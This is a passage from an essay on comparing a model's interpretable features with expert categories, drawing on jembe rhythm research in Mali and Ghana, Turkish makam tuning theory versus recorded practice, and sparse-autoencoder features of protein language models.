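The result for Woloso counts against the prediction. Manjanin seems to support it, but the extra variability was concentrated in the second half of the performances, when Manjanin was faster than the other pieces. Timing usually becomes less precise relative to the length of the beat as the tempo rises, so speed could explain the difference. However, three pieces are too few to rule out an effect of unevenness.

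The players also stayed together equally well in all three pieces. On average, each instrument was within about 6 to 12 milliseconds of the group's mean position, compared with typical differences of at least 20 to 30 milliseconds in European art music and jazz. Drums have sharper attacks than violins, so the comparison with other traditions is weak evidence about uneven timing. The comparison between jembe pieces is fairer because they use the same instruments.

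One drummer, Madu Jakite, played the main dundun (a cylindrical drum struck with a stick) in all 15 recordings, so some of the consistency could be his own. However, in *Extreme precision in rhythmic interaction is enabled by role-optimized sensorimotor coupling* (2021), Jacoby, Polak and London recorded four trios playing another piece, Suku, 72 times in all, and again found stable positions for the strokes, with slightly uneven subdivisions.

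Polak's summary of this research, *Empirical consistency of performance timings*, concludes that the precision is inconsistent with people perceiving the uneven patterns as deviations from an even pulse. This interpretation is reasonable, but the recordings measure only what drummers do. A player could have practised a deviation until it was stable and still hear an even pulse behind it.

### What Malian musicians hear

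In *Experimental evidence*, Polak describes a listening experiment that tested Kubik's claim more directly. Researchers created realistic versions of phrases from Manjanin with different timing. Some kept the original short–medium–long pattern, some were even, and some reversed it. Malian drummers and dancers could tell almost all the versions apart, and they preferred those closest to the original. If they had been correcting the uneven timing as they listened, the even version should have sounded much the same as the original. The dancers' responses are especially useful because they are less likely than the drummers' to come from years of practising the strokes.

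Polak, Jacoby and colleagues (2018), in *Rhythmic Prototypes Across Cultures*, compared musicians from different countries. In earlier experiments, Western participants who tried to copy an uneven two-note rhythm by tapping tended to pull it towards a 2:1 ratio. Psychologists explain this by supposing that listeners have a prototype, a typical example that attracts similar rhythms. If the prototypes come from biology alone, musicians everywhere should make the same errors, but if they also depend on experience, Malian drummers should have one near 58:42.

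The researchers tested 70 musicians: 18 drummers from Mali, 14 musicians from Germany (mostly classical percussionists), and 12 folk and 26 classical musicians from Bulgaria. The participants heard a short, noise-like cymbal sound through headphones and tapped along with one finger. Each rhythm repeated 38 times per trial. For every repetition, the researchers calculated

short share = 100 × short interval / (short interval + long interval).

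For the 58:42 rhythm, a perfect copy gives 42. A copy that drifts all the way to 2:1 gives 33.

At 120 beats per minute, the Malian drummers' average did not differ significantly from the target. The German group and both Bulgarian groups strongly distorted the rhythm towards 2:1, and their taps were less consistent. The whole distribution of the Malians' taps lay closer to the target, so their accurate average was not the result of errors in opposite directions cancelling out. With an even rhythm at the same speed, the Malians were no more consistent than the Germans, so they were not simply better at tapping.

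When a 60:40 rhythm repeated once a second, half the earlier speed, all four groups shifted it towards 2:1, even the Malians. The Bulgarian folk musicians shifted it least, probably because much Bulgarian dance music has long and short beats in a ratio of about 60:40. Polak and colleagues remark that a team that had run only this slower test in Mali would probably have concluded that rhythm categories are universal. Malian drummers use their uneven patterns for fast subdivisions, and they may not recognise a slow version as the same pattern. Musicians could likewise fail to recognise a model's feature if the analyst plays them clips that are too short, too slow or missing the other instruments.

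Tapping requires both hearing and movement, so the Malians' advantage might come partly from skill at movement. Earlier studies suggest that hearing matters more. People make nearly the same errors whether they tap with one hand or two or speak the rhythm as syllables, and their tapping errors predict which rhythms they can tell apart by listening alone. Polak and colleagues still accept that they cannot completely separate hearing from movement. The experiment and the Manjanin listening test, which required no tapping, together make it unlikely that movement skill alone explains the advantage.

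It is less clear whether the Malians have a separate category at 58:42. They might just hear and copy fast rhythms in this range more accurately. If 58:42 were a prototype, their copies of a nearby rhythm such as 55:45 should drift towards it, but the experiment could not test this because it included only one ratio between even and 2:1. The researchers also suggest that 58:42 and 2:1 could be two varieties of a single long–short category, as turquoise and olive are both shades of green. Testing more ratios and letting copying errors accumulate would help to decide between these possibilities.

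### A rhythm that drummers could name

In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) studied rhythms of three intervals by letting copying errors accumulate, as in a game of telephone. Participants tapped along to a repeating two-second cycle of three randomly spaced clicks. A computer then played their taps back as the next rhythm to copy. After five rounds, the rhythms had drifted towards the ones each group found most natural.

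The researchers tested 39 groups in 15 countries. In every group the rhythms clustered, mostly near ratios of small whole numbers such as 1:1:1 and 1:1:2, so rhythmic categories are not entirely local. But the strength of each category varied between groups, often in line with local music. For example, the 3:3:2 rhythm was strongest among dancers from the Malian village of Sagele, and it was prominent in 46% of the excerpts the researchers recorded there.

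Drummers in Bamako also had a category near 7:2:3, which is unusually complex. Some of them recognised the rhythm during the experiment and called it "Maraka", the name of the dance piece. In later interviews, the researchers played the drummers a synthesised version, and the drummers repeatedly gave the same name. This is strong evidence of a category that musicians use, because they identified the rhythm without its usual drums, dancers or melody. It is not evidence for the 58:42 pattern, because the experiment used intervals of at least 300 milliseconds, longer than either part of the 58:42 beat in the tapping test.

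The name also indicates that the drummers group rhythms by dance rather than by whether their subdivisions are even. According to Polak, London and Jacoby, local players and dancers do not find uneven subdivisions irregular or especially difficult, and they do not distinguish them conceptually from even ones. Bamako drummers can tell Maraka from Manjanin, but the grouping of Manjanin and Woloso as "uneven" pieces came from the researchers. A drummer asked whether a feature's clips were even or uneven might answer inconsistently despite hearing every difference. Asking which dance the rhythm belonged to would probably work better.

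Jacoby and colleagues found that university students and online participants from different countries were more similar to each other and to people in the United States than other groups were. Analysts who recruit raters online to judge a model's features may therefore miss local categories, even if the raters live in the right country.

### The pattern in Ghana

Concluding that African rhythm in general has an uneven pulse would repeat the mistake of the older theories, which relied heavily on music from southern Ghana. In *From Mali to Ghana*, Polak therefore looked for uneven subdivisions in the drumming of three Ghanaian peoples: the Dagbamba in the north, the Ewe in the south-east, and the Asante in the south and centre. The table gives some of the timings as percentages of a beat, alongside the values an even pulse would produce. The lunga is an hourglass-shaped drum, and the kidi is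 another drum.

| People | Piece and instrument | Measured | With an even pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dagbamba | Nun Da Nyuli, lunga | 41:59 | 33:67 |
| Dagbamba | Tora, lunga | 57:43 | 67:33 |
| Ewe | Gahu, bell | 75:76:100:98:51 | 75:75:100:100:50 |
| Ewe | Kpegisu, kidi | 30:40:30 | 33:33:33 |
| Ewe | Kpegisu, rattle | 32:35:33 | 33:33:33 |
| Asante | Dansuom, bell | 74:74:52 | 75:75:50 |

The two Dagbamba pieces have clearly uneven subdivisions, and the timing in Tora is nearly the same as the Malian 58:42 ratio. The Asante recordings and four of the five Ewe pieces showed no sign of an uneven pulse. The old theory is right about the pulse in this repertoire, and the 12/8 time signature that Agawu recommends for Ewe drumming does not hide an uneven pulse.

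Kpegisu, the other Ewe piece, is harder to classify. Its kidi player lengthens the middle subdivision, but the rattle is almost even and the bell does not follow the kidi's pattern. Polak concludes that the unevenness adds to the feel of the piece without being a norm for the whole ensemble. The players are still aware of it, and the Ewe master drummer Godwin Agbeli said that playing this way "feels faster and more lively". Musicians can therefore recognise an uneven pattern and value it as a style of playing, which is close to what theorists meant by expressive timing. The same measured pattern can be a basic division of the beat in one tradition and an expressive choice in another.

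The evidence from Ghana is also thinner than the evidence from Mali. Polak chose the two Dagbamba pieces because he could hear that they were uneven, so they show that the pattern occurs there but not how common it is. The lunga timings come from studio recordings of one drummer, Abubakari Lunna. Field recordings of other players gave similar results, but those measurements are less certain because the sounds of the different drums overlap. The study includes no listening tests. The American scholar David Locke hears Tora as a combination of two competing subdivisions, one in twos and one in threes, while Polak hears a single uneven subdivision that accommodates both. Dagbamba drummers and dancers might be able to settle the question by listening to retimed versions of the piece, like those researchers made of Manjanin.

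### Xylophones on a synthesiser

The Malian studies found that performers respect a distinction that notation leaves out. Measurement can produce distinctions that performers do not make, and the ethnomusicologist Simha Arom developed a way to detect these. He studied the music of Central Africa, where musicians rarely talk about scales or intervals as such, so asking them which scale an instrument has is of little use. Measuring the instrument does not show how much variation they would accept.

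Suppose one xylophone divides the octave into five equal steps of 240 cents, and another has steps of 220, 260, 240, 230 and 250 cents. They might have different scales, or the maker of the second might have aimed for equal steps and missed, or might have considered the differences unimportant. Hornbostel, who had only the instruments and some travellers' reports, tended to read a principle into such numbers.

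Around 1990 Arom and his colleagues took a synthesiser to the Central African Republic. They laid wooden strips over the keys so that xylophone players could strike them with their own mallets, and they programmed xylophone-like sounds in several tunings. The musicians played their usual pieces and accepted or rejected each tuning. If something sounded wrong, the researchers could change it immediately and the musicians could try again. The musicians accepted tunings with somewhat different step sizes as the same scale. The scale was therefore a category with some tolerance, and a list of exact intervals would have overstated its precision.

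Fürniss (2014), in *Recherches ethnomusicologiques en Afrique centrale*, credits Arom with showing that methods from linguistics can be applied to oral musical traditions. A linguist can replace one sound in a word with another and ask a speaker whether it is still the same word. The speaker can answer without a theory of sounds, just as the xylophone players could judge whether the music was right without a theory of scales.

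*Study of African Scales*, which describes later experiments with singers in Cameroon, argues that interactive methods seem to be the only way to understand the principles of these scales. This may be too strong, since watching makers tune their instruments also provides evidence. But interaction has a clear advantage over playing people examples. A polite musician might accept any tuning a visitor plays. If several musicians start from different wrong tunings and adjust them to nearly the same place, politeness is a much less likely explanation.

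The same approach could work for a model's features. A feature that separated the two hypothetical xylophones would be detecting a real difference in sound, but the players might consider the two scales the same. If a feature can steer a generator, researchers could let musicians adjust its strength until the music sounded right. They could then ask at what point the music became a different piece, a different style or a mistake.

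### Regularities that nobody names

Musicians may not recognise a pattern even though they produce it reliably, just as English speakers seldom notice that they pronounce the p in "pin" and "spin" differently. In its account of the tapping experiment, the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) attributes rhythm perception mainly to implicit learning, in which people pick up patterns from their surroundings without instruction, and compares this to how young children learn language.

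The recordings of Suku contain a likely example. The lead jembe player tends to strike slightly early, the accompanying jembe player on time and the dundun player slightly late. The differences are only about 5 to 10 milliseconds. The two jembe players in each trio repeatedly exchanged roles, so Jacoby and colleagues could separate the effect of the role from that of the player. In a simple analysis, role accounted for 57% of the variation in how early or late the players were on average, the choice of trio for 2% and the exchange of players for less than 1%. This suggests that the same drummer tends to play early when leading and on time when accompanying.

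Players can adjust to one another's timing without consciously noticing the deviations, so drummers might well be unable to hear this pattern in a clip or describe it. A feature that detected the pattern would still reflect something true about how they play. But it would be misleading to present the pattern as a category of Malian music on the same level as Maraka or Manjanin, which people name, dance to and tell apart.

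A pattern that performers do not recognise might be a side effect of the instrument or the body. This would not explain the uneven subdivisions of Manjanin, because the same drummers play Maraka almost evenly on the same drums. It could explain the early strokes in Suku, since the lead part is more complex and that alone may affect its timing. Researchers could move the lead part 10 milliseconds later in a recording and ask Malian drummers and dancers which version they prefer. A consistent preference would mean that the timing matters to them even though they have no word for it. If they had no preference, the pattern might still help to explain how the players stay together, but there would be little reason to add it to a taxonomy of the music.

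## What to do when expert theory and expert practice disagree

The evidence about jembe drumming came from how musicians play and what they hear. Turkish art music also has an official theory, taught in conservatories, that lists the notes of each makam, but leading musicians do not play exactly those notes. An analyst who wants to compare a model's features with expert categories therefore has to decide whether to believe the theorists or the performers.

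### Arel's 24 notes

The theory is mainly the work of Hüseyin Sadettin Arel (1880–1955), who published it as a series of articles in 1948. It divides the octave into 24 unequal steps. Yarman and Karaosmanoğlu (2014), in *"Yarman-36 Makam Tone-System" for Turkish Art Music*, explain where the notes come from. One starts from a single note and goes up eleven pure fifths of 702 cents, then returns to the same note and goes up twelve pure fourths of 498 cents. After k steps,

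position = 702 × k (for fifths) or 498 × k (for fourths), minus 1200 × (number of whole octaves).

The starting note, the eleven fifths and the twelve fourths make 24 notes. In order of pitch, neighbouring notes are about 23, 67 or 90 cents apart.

Turkish musicians usually measure intervals in commas. An octave has 53 commas, so each is about 22.6 cents. A whole tone, the distance from C to D, is 9 commas. Arel's system has notes at 4, 5 and 8 commas above the lower note, but none at 6 or 7.

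In the theory, a makam is essentially a scale chosen from these 24 notes, with one of them as the tonic. Arel described 113 makams this way.

### C major as the basic scale

Gedik and Bozkurt (2009) describe the politics behind Arel's theory in *Evaluation of the Makam Scale Theory of Arel for Music Information Retrieval*. Arel wrote when traditional art music had powerful opponents. A few years after the revolution of 1923, the Turkish government closed the schools and religious lodges that taught this music, and banned it from the radio between 1934 and 1936. Officials regarded it as a relic of the Ottoman past that was neither Western nor properly Turkish.

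Arel tried to prove that it was both. He counted all earlier theorists as ethnic Turks, although many were not. He invented a family of bowed instruments in five sizes, from soprano to double bass. He made a makam called *çargâh* the basic scale of his system and gave it the same notes as C major. According to Gedik and Bozkurt, no such makam existed before. His theory gained official recognition after the first state conservatory of Turkish music opened in 1976, and it is now the basis of music education and notation.

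Öztürk (2018), in *How was the traditional makam theory westernized for the sake of modernization?*, argues that the reform changed the concept of a makam. Ottoman writers from the fifteenth century onwards described a makam as a way of moving from an initial note to a final one. Arel and other modernisers treated it as an octave scale whose notes have harmonic functions, such as tonic and dominant. Cholevas (2021), in *Theory by and for whom?*, goes further, claiming that the reformers were Western-trained musicians who did not know how makam music worked. This seems too strong in Arel's case, since Gedik and Bozkurt note that he had studied with the head of a dervish lodge, where musicians passed on the tradition.

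Arel's motives are a good reason to check the theory, but they do not make it false, just as a Western origin does not rule out Agawu's time signature for Ewe drumming. The theory gives an exact pitch for every note of every makam, so researchers can compare it with recordings.

### From a recording to a scale

Bozkurt's *Pitch Histogram based analysis of Makam Music in Turkey* describes the usual method. A program tracks the pitch of a solo recording from moment to moment, then builds a histogram of how much time the musician spent at each pitch. For Turkish music, researchers use bins a third of a comma wide, or about 7.5 cents, which gives 159 bins per octave.

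Histograms of different recordings do not line up at first, because Turkish musicians choose from about a dozen reference pitches. The program therefore has to find the tonic of each recording. It slides the recording's histogram r along a template t, a typical histogram for the same makam, and calculates the mismatch at every shift n:

distance(n) = the average over all bins k of |r(k + n) − t(k)|.

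The shift with the smallest distance shows where the tonic is. In a test on 118 recordings, the program made one mistake, taking the dominant for the tonic. The template comes from other recordings, not from Arel's scales, so this step does not favour the theory.

Once the histograms share a tonic, researchers average the histograms for each makam and find the peaks, which are the pitches where musicians spend the most time. They can then measure how far each peak is from the corresponding note in the theory.

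In 2009 a team of four that included Bozkurt, Yarman and Karaosmanoğlu used this method on recordings by master musicians in nine makams. They compared the peaks with five tuning systems: Arel's 24-note system, a rival 24-note system, and systems of 41, 48 and 53 notes. Yarman and Karaosmanoğlu report that the rival system matched the recordings almost as well as the 53-note system. They also say research has firmly established that Arel's system does not reliably reflect practice. Neither was a neutral judge, because Yarman had designed the rival system and Karaosmanoğlu had led the development of music software that uses 53 notes.

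A close match is also easier with more notes, as it was for Hornbostel's cycle of 23 fifths. *Search for an optimal tonal-system for an authentic Turkish soundscape* (Yarman, 2020) compared more systems against the same peaks and found that Yarman's own 79-note system fitted best, to within 7 or 8 cents. But 79 notes spread almost evenly over an octave are about 15 cents apart, so nearly any pitch would be within 8 cents of one of them. Testing whether the theory gives the right notes for each makam is more informative.

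### The second note of Uşşak

Gedik and Bozkurt made this comparison using 172 recordings of prominent musicians in nine makams that make up about half of the current repertoire. The table shows their results for Uşşak, measured upwards from the tonic. I converted the differences to cents.

| Note of the scale | Theory (commas) | Recordings (commas) | Difference (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 8 | 6.7 | −29 |
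| Third | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Fourth | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Fifth | 31 | 31.3 | +7 |
| Sixth | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Seventh | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Octave | 53 | 53 | 0 |

Most of the scale fits the theory almost perfectly, but musicians play the second note 29 cents below its theoretical pitch. In the makam Hüseyni the second note is lower still, at 6.3 commas instead of the theoretical 8, a difference of 38 cents. Across the nine makams, six notes differed from the theory by at least a comma, and the recordings contained two more notes that are not in the theory.

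Choosing a different note from Arel's 24 would not solve the problem in Uşşak, because 6.7 commas falls between two of them, at 5 and 8 commas. A theorist would have to add a note that does not come from the chain of fifths and fourths. Gedik and Bozkurt point out that this would be a small change to a computer program but a large one to the theory, whose 24 notes support Arel's claims about the music's Turkish and Western character.

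According to Yarman and Karaosmanoğlu, performers already deal with the gap between theory and practice by telling one another to play a note one, two or three commas higher or lower than written.

The figure of 6.7 commas is itself a simplification. Cholevas traced the pitch of an Uşşak improvisation by the clarinettist Şükrü Tunar and found that the second note covers a range of pitches, gradually sinking as the tonic pulls it down. A theory that replaced 8 commas with 6.7 would be closer to the average but still treat a moving note as fixed.

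### What twelve bins would hide

Researchers who study Western music often use histograms with only twelve bins, one for each semitone. Arel's 24 notes fall into these bins in pairs, which erases every distinction he added to the Western scale. For example, the notes at 90 and 114 cents share one bin, and those at 180 and 204 cents share the next.

The theoretical scales of Uşşak and Nihavend differ only in their second note, which is at 8 commas in Uşşak and 9 in Nihavend. With twelve bins per octave, both become the ordinary Western minor scale. In the recordings, however, musicians play the two notes at 6.7 and 9.7 commas, about 68 cents apart, which is three times the theoretical difference. An analyst using twelve bins could easily miss this.

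The second note of Uşşak would also look unstable. At about 152 cents, it is almost exactly on the 150-cent boundary between two bins, so small variations in playing would put it in one bin or the other, like the 58:42 beat in Western notation. The histogram would seem to show musicians alternating between two Western notes.

### Sorting with the wrong intervals

Although the theory gets some intervals wrong, it may still be good enough for telling makams apart. To find out, Gedik and Bozkurt turned each of Arel's nine scales into an artificial histogram. They placed a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 2 commas at each theoretical note μ and added the curves together. Apart from a constant,

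template(x) = the sum over all notes μ of exp(−(x − μ)² / (2 × 2²)).

They then assigned each recording to the makam with the most similar template. This was correct for 114 of the 172 recordings, or 66%, where random guessing would get about 11%. The researchers also tried several improvements. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the nine makams and multiplied by 100.

| Source of the templates | Average F1 |
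|---|---|
| Arel's theory | 64 |
| Arel's theory with one note added to the makam Segah | 67.5 |
| Intervals measured in recordings | 70 |
| Measured intervals, weighted by how prominent each note is | 75 |
| Average histograms of recordings, without any theory | 77.5 |

Gedik and Bozkurt conclude that the theory is successful overall and, with a few corrections, a sound basis for computer analysis. But its accuracy varied widely between makams. The theory's templates identified all 20 Hicaz recordings but only 6 of the 20 in Hüseyni and 5 of the 14 in Hüzzam. The other nine Hüzzam recordings were all misclassified as Segah, which has a similar histogram in practice.

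Of the 6-point improvement from 64 to 70, the researchers attribute 4.5 points to adding the two notes that the theory lacked and 1.5 to correcting notes in the wrong place. When they replaced Arel's intervals with measured ones, the score for Uşşak fell from 57 to 54 and the score for Hüseyni from 39 to 31, even though the theory is least accurate about the second notes of these two makams.

The width of the curves helps to explain this. At a note 1.3 commas from its theoretical position, like the second of Uşşak, the curve is still at 81% of its full height. The missing note in Segah is 4 commas from its nearest theoretical neighbour, and the template there is only about 18% as high as at a peak. The method therefore tolerates displaced notes much better than missing ones. Some tolerance is reasonable because players vary their pitch, but the researchers chose the width by rule of thumb,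 and narrower curves might have made the theory fit less well.

The corrected templates may also have had an advantage, because Gedik and Bozkurt took the corrections from average histograms and do not describe testing them on separate recordings. This would not affect the score of 64, since Arel's scales did not come from these recordings. The recordings were improvisations, in which musicians often spend an estimated 10 to 30% of the time in other makams. Such passages could have made sorting harder and might account for some of the unexpected notes.

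The result still makes sense, because sorting only requires the scales to differ from one another in roughly the right ways. Hicaz has an unusually wide step between its second and third notes, which measures 272 cents in the theory, about 288 in the recordings and 300 on a piano. Any of these values separates Hicaz from Uşşak or Rast, which have no step much wider than a whole tone.

Altun and Egermann (2020) found a similar result with listeners in *Temperament Systems Influence Emotion Induction but not Makam Recognition Performance in Turkish Makam Music*. They gave 19 Western-trained music students a one-hour class on Hicaz, using Arel's tuning for one group and the twelve equal semitones for the other. Afterwards the students recognised Hicaz more often, and the tuning made no significant difference. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. It also treated Arel's tuning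 as the original, so both groups heard approximations of the intervals that masters play.

An analyst can therefore accept one part of the expert taxonomy and doubt another. Theorists and performers largely agree on the names of makams, even though they disagree about the intervals. If a model's features do not match these names, the analyst cannot blame the mismatch on Arel's intervals alone. Suppose, however, that a feature is active whenever a melody rests about 150 cents above the tonic. Performers would recognize this pitch as the second note of Uşşak, but Arel's theory has no such note, so an analyst who relied on the theory might call the feature an error or a new concept.

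### Performers who defer to the theory

Asking performers does not always settle the matter. Gedik and Bozkurt report that performers respect Arel's theory so highly that they hesitate to contradict it, even when musicologists' measurements show that their playing differs from it. The evidence is thin, since it consists of private accounts, one of them second-hand, of sessions with two musicians, Necdet Yaşar and Niyazi Sayın. But both are among the most respected players of their generation, and less eminent musicians would probably find it harder to disagree with the official theory.

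Deference may not fully explain the hesitation. Musicians in Egypt, where official theory also differs from practice, speak of "shrinking" an interval that is large in the theory. A Turkish performer might likewise treat the written second of Uşşak as the name of a note that every trained player knows to lower, not as a claim about its frequency. If so, the performer would see no contradiction to admit. Reading the notation literally would still give a foreign student or a computer the wrong pitch.

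Arom's synthesiser method would let researchers find out which note performers intend without anyone having to criticise Arel. If performers started with the second note of Uşşak at various wrong pitches and most of them adjusted it to about 150 cents, the researchers would know that they intended the lower note.

### When the theory changes the music

The recordings may also reflect the theory. Before the reforms, students learned by *meşk*, an apprenticeship in which they memorised a large repertoire in long sessions with a master. Cholevas writes that conservatory students may now get only one hour of individual teaching a week and that they learn mainly from notation. Large ensembles that play in unison have also left less room for individual intonation. If students learn to play the notes as written, later recordings will fit the theory better, much as Hacking feared that classifying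 people would change them. The closer fit would not show that Arel had described the older music correctly.

Gedik and Bozkurt doubt that the theory has created a new practice, though they accept that westernisation has affected how people play. Their recordings span roughly the whole twentieth century and include performances by the lute player Tanburi Cemil Bey, who died in 1916, and his son Mesut Cemil, who died in 1963. In Hicaz, the father played the fourth note at 21.3 commas and the son at 21.7, while the theory puts it at 22. The son is closer to the theory, but he differs from his father by only about 9 cents, little more than one bin of the histogram, and two players from one family are too few to establish a trend.

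A better test would group recordings by date and by how the musicians had trained, then compare the second note of Uşşak across the groups. A rise from about 150 cents towards 181 among conservatory-trained players would suggest that the theory had influenced them. The test would also need to consider instruments separately. Yarman and Karaosmanoğlu explain that makers of the *kanun*, a plucked zither, use electronic tuners to set some of its levers at Western semitones and then divide each semitone into six. The notes in a kanun recording could therefore be closer to Western tuning whatever the player had learned.

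The same problem affects models. If most of the Turkish music in a model's training data is recent, the model could learn Arel's intervals from players who were taught them at a conservatory. Its features would then agree with the theory but might fit recordings from 1910 poorly.

### The order of the notes

Histograms also leave out the *seyir*, or melodic progression, which many musicians consider essential. It includes the direction of the melody, its typical phrases and the notes on which it pauses. The composer and writer Cinuçen Tanrıkorur described a makam as 20% pitch and 80% seyir. Uşşak and Beyati, for example, have the same notes in Arel's system, so histogram templates built from his scales could not distinguish them. But a melody in Uşşak rises from the tonic, while one in Beyati begins around the dominant and lingers there before descending.

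Akkoç, Sethares and Karaosmanoğlu (2014) tested the importance of pitch and progression in *Experiments on the Relationship between Perde and Seyir in Turkish Makam Music*. They asked three masters, including Yaşar and Sayın, to name the makam of computer-generated melodies. In one experiment, a program chose notes at random but kept each note about as common as in real pieces. All three masters still recognised Hicaz. For Uşşak, one answered Beyati, another heard Beyati or a third makam, and Yaşar heard no makam. Masters can therefore identify a makam with a distinctive scale from pitch alone, but less reliably when several makams have similar notes.

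In another experiment, the researchers combined the notes of one makam with the progression of another. All three masters answered Muhayyer when they heard the notes of Uşşak with the progression of Muhayyer, and Nihavend when they heard the notes of Nihavend with the progression of Suzinak. Akkoç and colleagues suggest that listeners tend to follow the progression when the two scales are similar and the pitches when the scales are very different. One of their examples does not fit this rule, since all three masters followed the progression of Hüseyni even though the notes came from Mahur, which has a very different scale. The experiment shows that both cues matter, but three listeners and eight melodies are too few to establish Tanrıkorur's proportions.

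Öztürk wants theorists to return to the older Ottoman approach, which puts melodic movement first. The experiments support giving movement more weight, though the random Hicaz melodies show that a theory of movement alone would also be incomplete. A feature that separates Uşşak from Beyati could therefore be detecting a distinction that masters make but Arel's scales omit. An analyst could check by shuffling the notes of the recordings, which leaves the histogram unchanged. If the feature then stopped separating the two makams, it would depend on the order of the notes and not just on their pitches.

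## How a discovered category can prove its worth

A feature that separates Uşşak from Beyati matches a distinction that Turkish masters already make. Many other features match nothing that musicians name. To add one of these to the expert categories, an analyst needs a better reason than a set of clips that sound alike. Four kinds of evidence could provide that reason.

A new category should help to predict something that the existing categories do not. The improvement is

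gain = H(outcome | old categories) − H(outcome | old categories and new feature),

where H is again entropy. Suppose that half the phrases in every makam end on the tonic, so that knowing the makam leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the ending. A certain feature is active at the start of half the phrases in each makam. If 90% of those phrases end on the tonic, compared with 10% of the others, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. The analyst has to calculate this on new recordings, to guard against a lucky match.

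Another kind of evidence comes from changing the feature inside the model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the feature's supposed meaning implies. This tells us more about the model than about music, since a pattern in music can be real even if the model does not use the feature that tracks it.

The other two tests use evidence from outside the model. In one, researchers check whether an independent measurement confirms the pattern. In the other, they check whether people can learn the category from examples and apply it to new cases. Researchers have taken these tests further with proteins and chess than with music.

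### Proteins with missing labels

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. Each layer of this version represents an amino acid with 320 numbers, which the SAEs rewrote as combinations of 10,240 features. Singh and colleagues later drew on this study to decide which MusicGen features were too rare or too common to keep.

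Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 expert categories from Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators label parts of proteins, such as the sites where other molecules attach. They picked the best matches on 25,000 proteins and checked them on another 25,000.

The usual F1 score did not suit this comparison. One feature is active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a protein section hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, so its F1 was about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. Similarly, in music, a feature that responds only to a raga's signature phrase would have low recall if the analyst counted every second of a performance, but high recall if the analyst counted whole performances.

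Simon and Zou counted a feature as matching a label if its F1 score was above 0.5. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a label, covering up to 143 different labels. Among the model's own neurons, at most 46 in a layer matched, covering 15 labels. As a control, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs. These SAEs had hundreds of features for single amino acids but none that matched a Swiss-Prot label. This result is reassuring because Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores often could not tell trained language models from random ones.

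Across the layers, however, fewer than 20% of the features matched a label. Experts have labelled only part of what they could, so the rest are not necessarily new biology. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading catalogue of short functional patterns held only about 350 of them in 2025, because identifying each one takes slow experimental work. Some unmatched features detect things that biologists already know about. One responds to a structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, which has no label in Swiss-Prot.

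To interpret features without relying on the labels, Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 of them and use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate each one. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the feature matched a label. But Claude also received the database's information about each protein, so it may often have recognised a familiar protein family.

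Onkar Gujral and colleagues at MIT (2025) used Claude in a similar way, after expanding lists of 480 activations to about 20,000 features. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, the features most often represented protein families and certain functions, such as metabolic processes. Gujral expects that people could learn new biology from much more powerful models of this kind. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also presents new biology as a possibility.

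The clearest successes so far came from features that matched a label but were also active on a protein without it, which an F1 score counts as an error. One of Simon and Zou's features is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated this feature had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the remaining protein, the region around the active amino acid closely resembled the labelled examples, and another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif. Similarly, a feature for the peptidase S1 domain was active on a protein without that label, and InterPro listed the domain. In both cases, the feature's activation was correct and Swiss-Prot was missing a label.

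InterPro is a useful check but not a fully independent one, because it also identifies domains largely from their sequences. Its entries confirmed only that the motif or domain was somewhere in the protein. Simon and Zou say that apparent errors often indicate missing labels, but they support this with selected examples, not a success rate. They also used another feature and one labelled protein to infer where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, and they acknowledge that this proposal still needs validation. Silberg, Simon and Zou have since developed a more systematic procedure in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (2025). It compares features with over 20 sources of labels and also compares the local structures of proteins.

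Biologists already had categories for Nudix boxes and peptidase S1 domains, so these discoveries filled gaps in the records but added no new categories. The same could easily happen in music. A catalogue might list a Turkish improvisation only under its main makam, even though the musician spends a minute of it in Hicaz. A feature for Hicaz that activated during that minute would seem to be wrong, but a trained listener could quickly confirm that the catalogue was incomplete.

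### Experiments on protein features

Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect the model's predictions. Collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. The researchers took three features that follow this pattern and increased them at one glycine in a short chain. The model then gave glycine a higher probability three positions later, where they had altered nothing, and the effect continued more weakly at further repeats. Three other features, which respond to glycine in general, affected only the altered position. This difference is good evidence that the first three features represent the repeating pattern and not just the amino acid, although biologists already knew the pattern.

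Laboratory measurements can test a feature without relying on any database. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) reports that a protein lost more of its function when a mutation reduced a feature's activity at more positions. The researchers found the features without using the laboratory results, but they chose ones that matched known labels, such as binding sites. The experiment therefore supports the features' connection with function but does not establish a new category.

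A test can also lack independence in less obvious ways. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) studies nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some of its features correspond to amino acids that experts knew help nanobodies withstand heat, and others suggest new candidates. But the researchers trained the model on heat-stability measurements before extracting the features, so a link between a feature and stability in the same data is expected. A proper test would be to measure the heat stability of nanobodies with and without the candidate amino acids.

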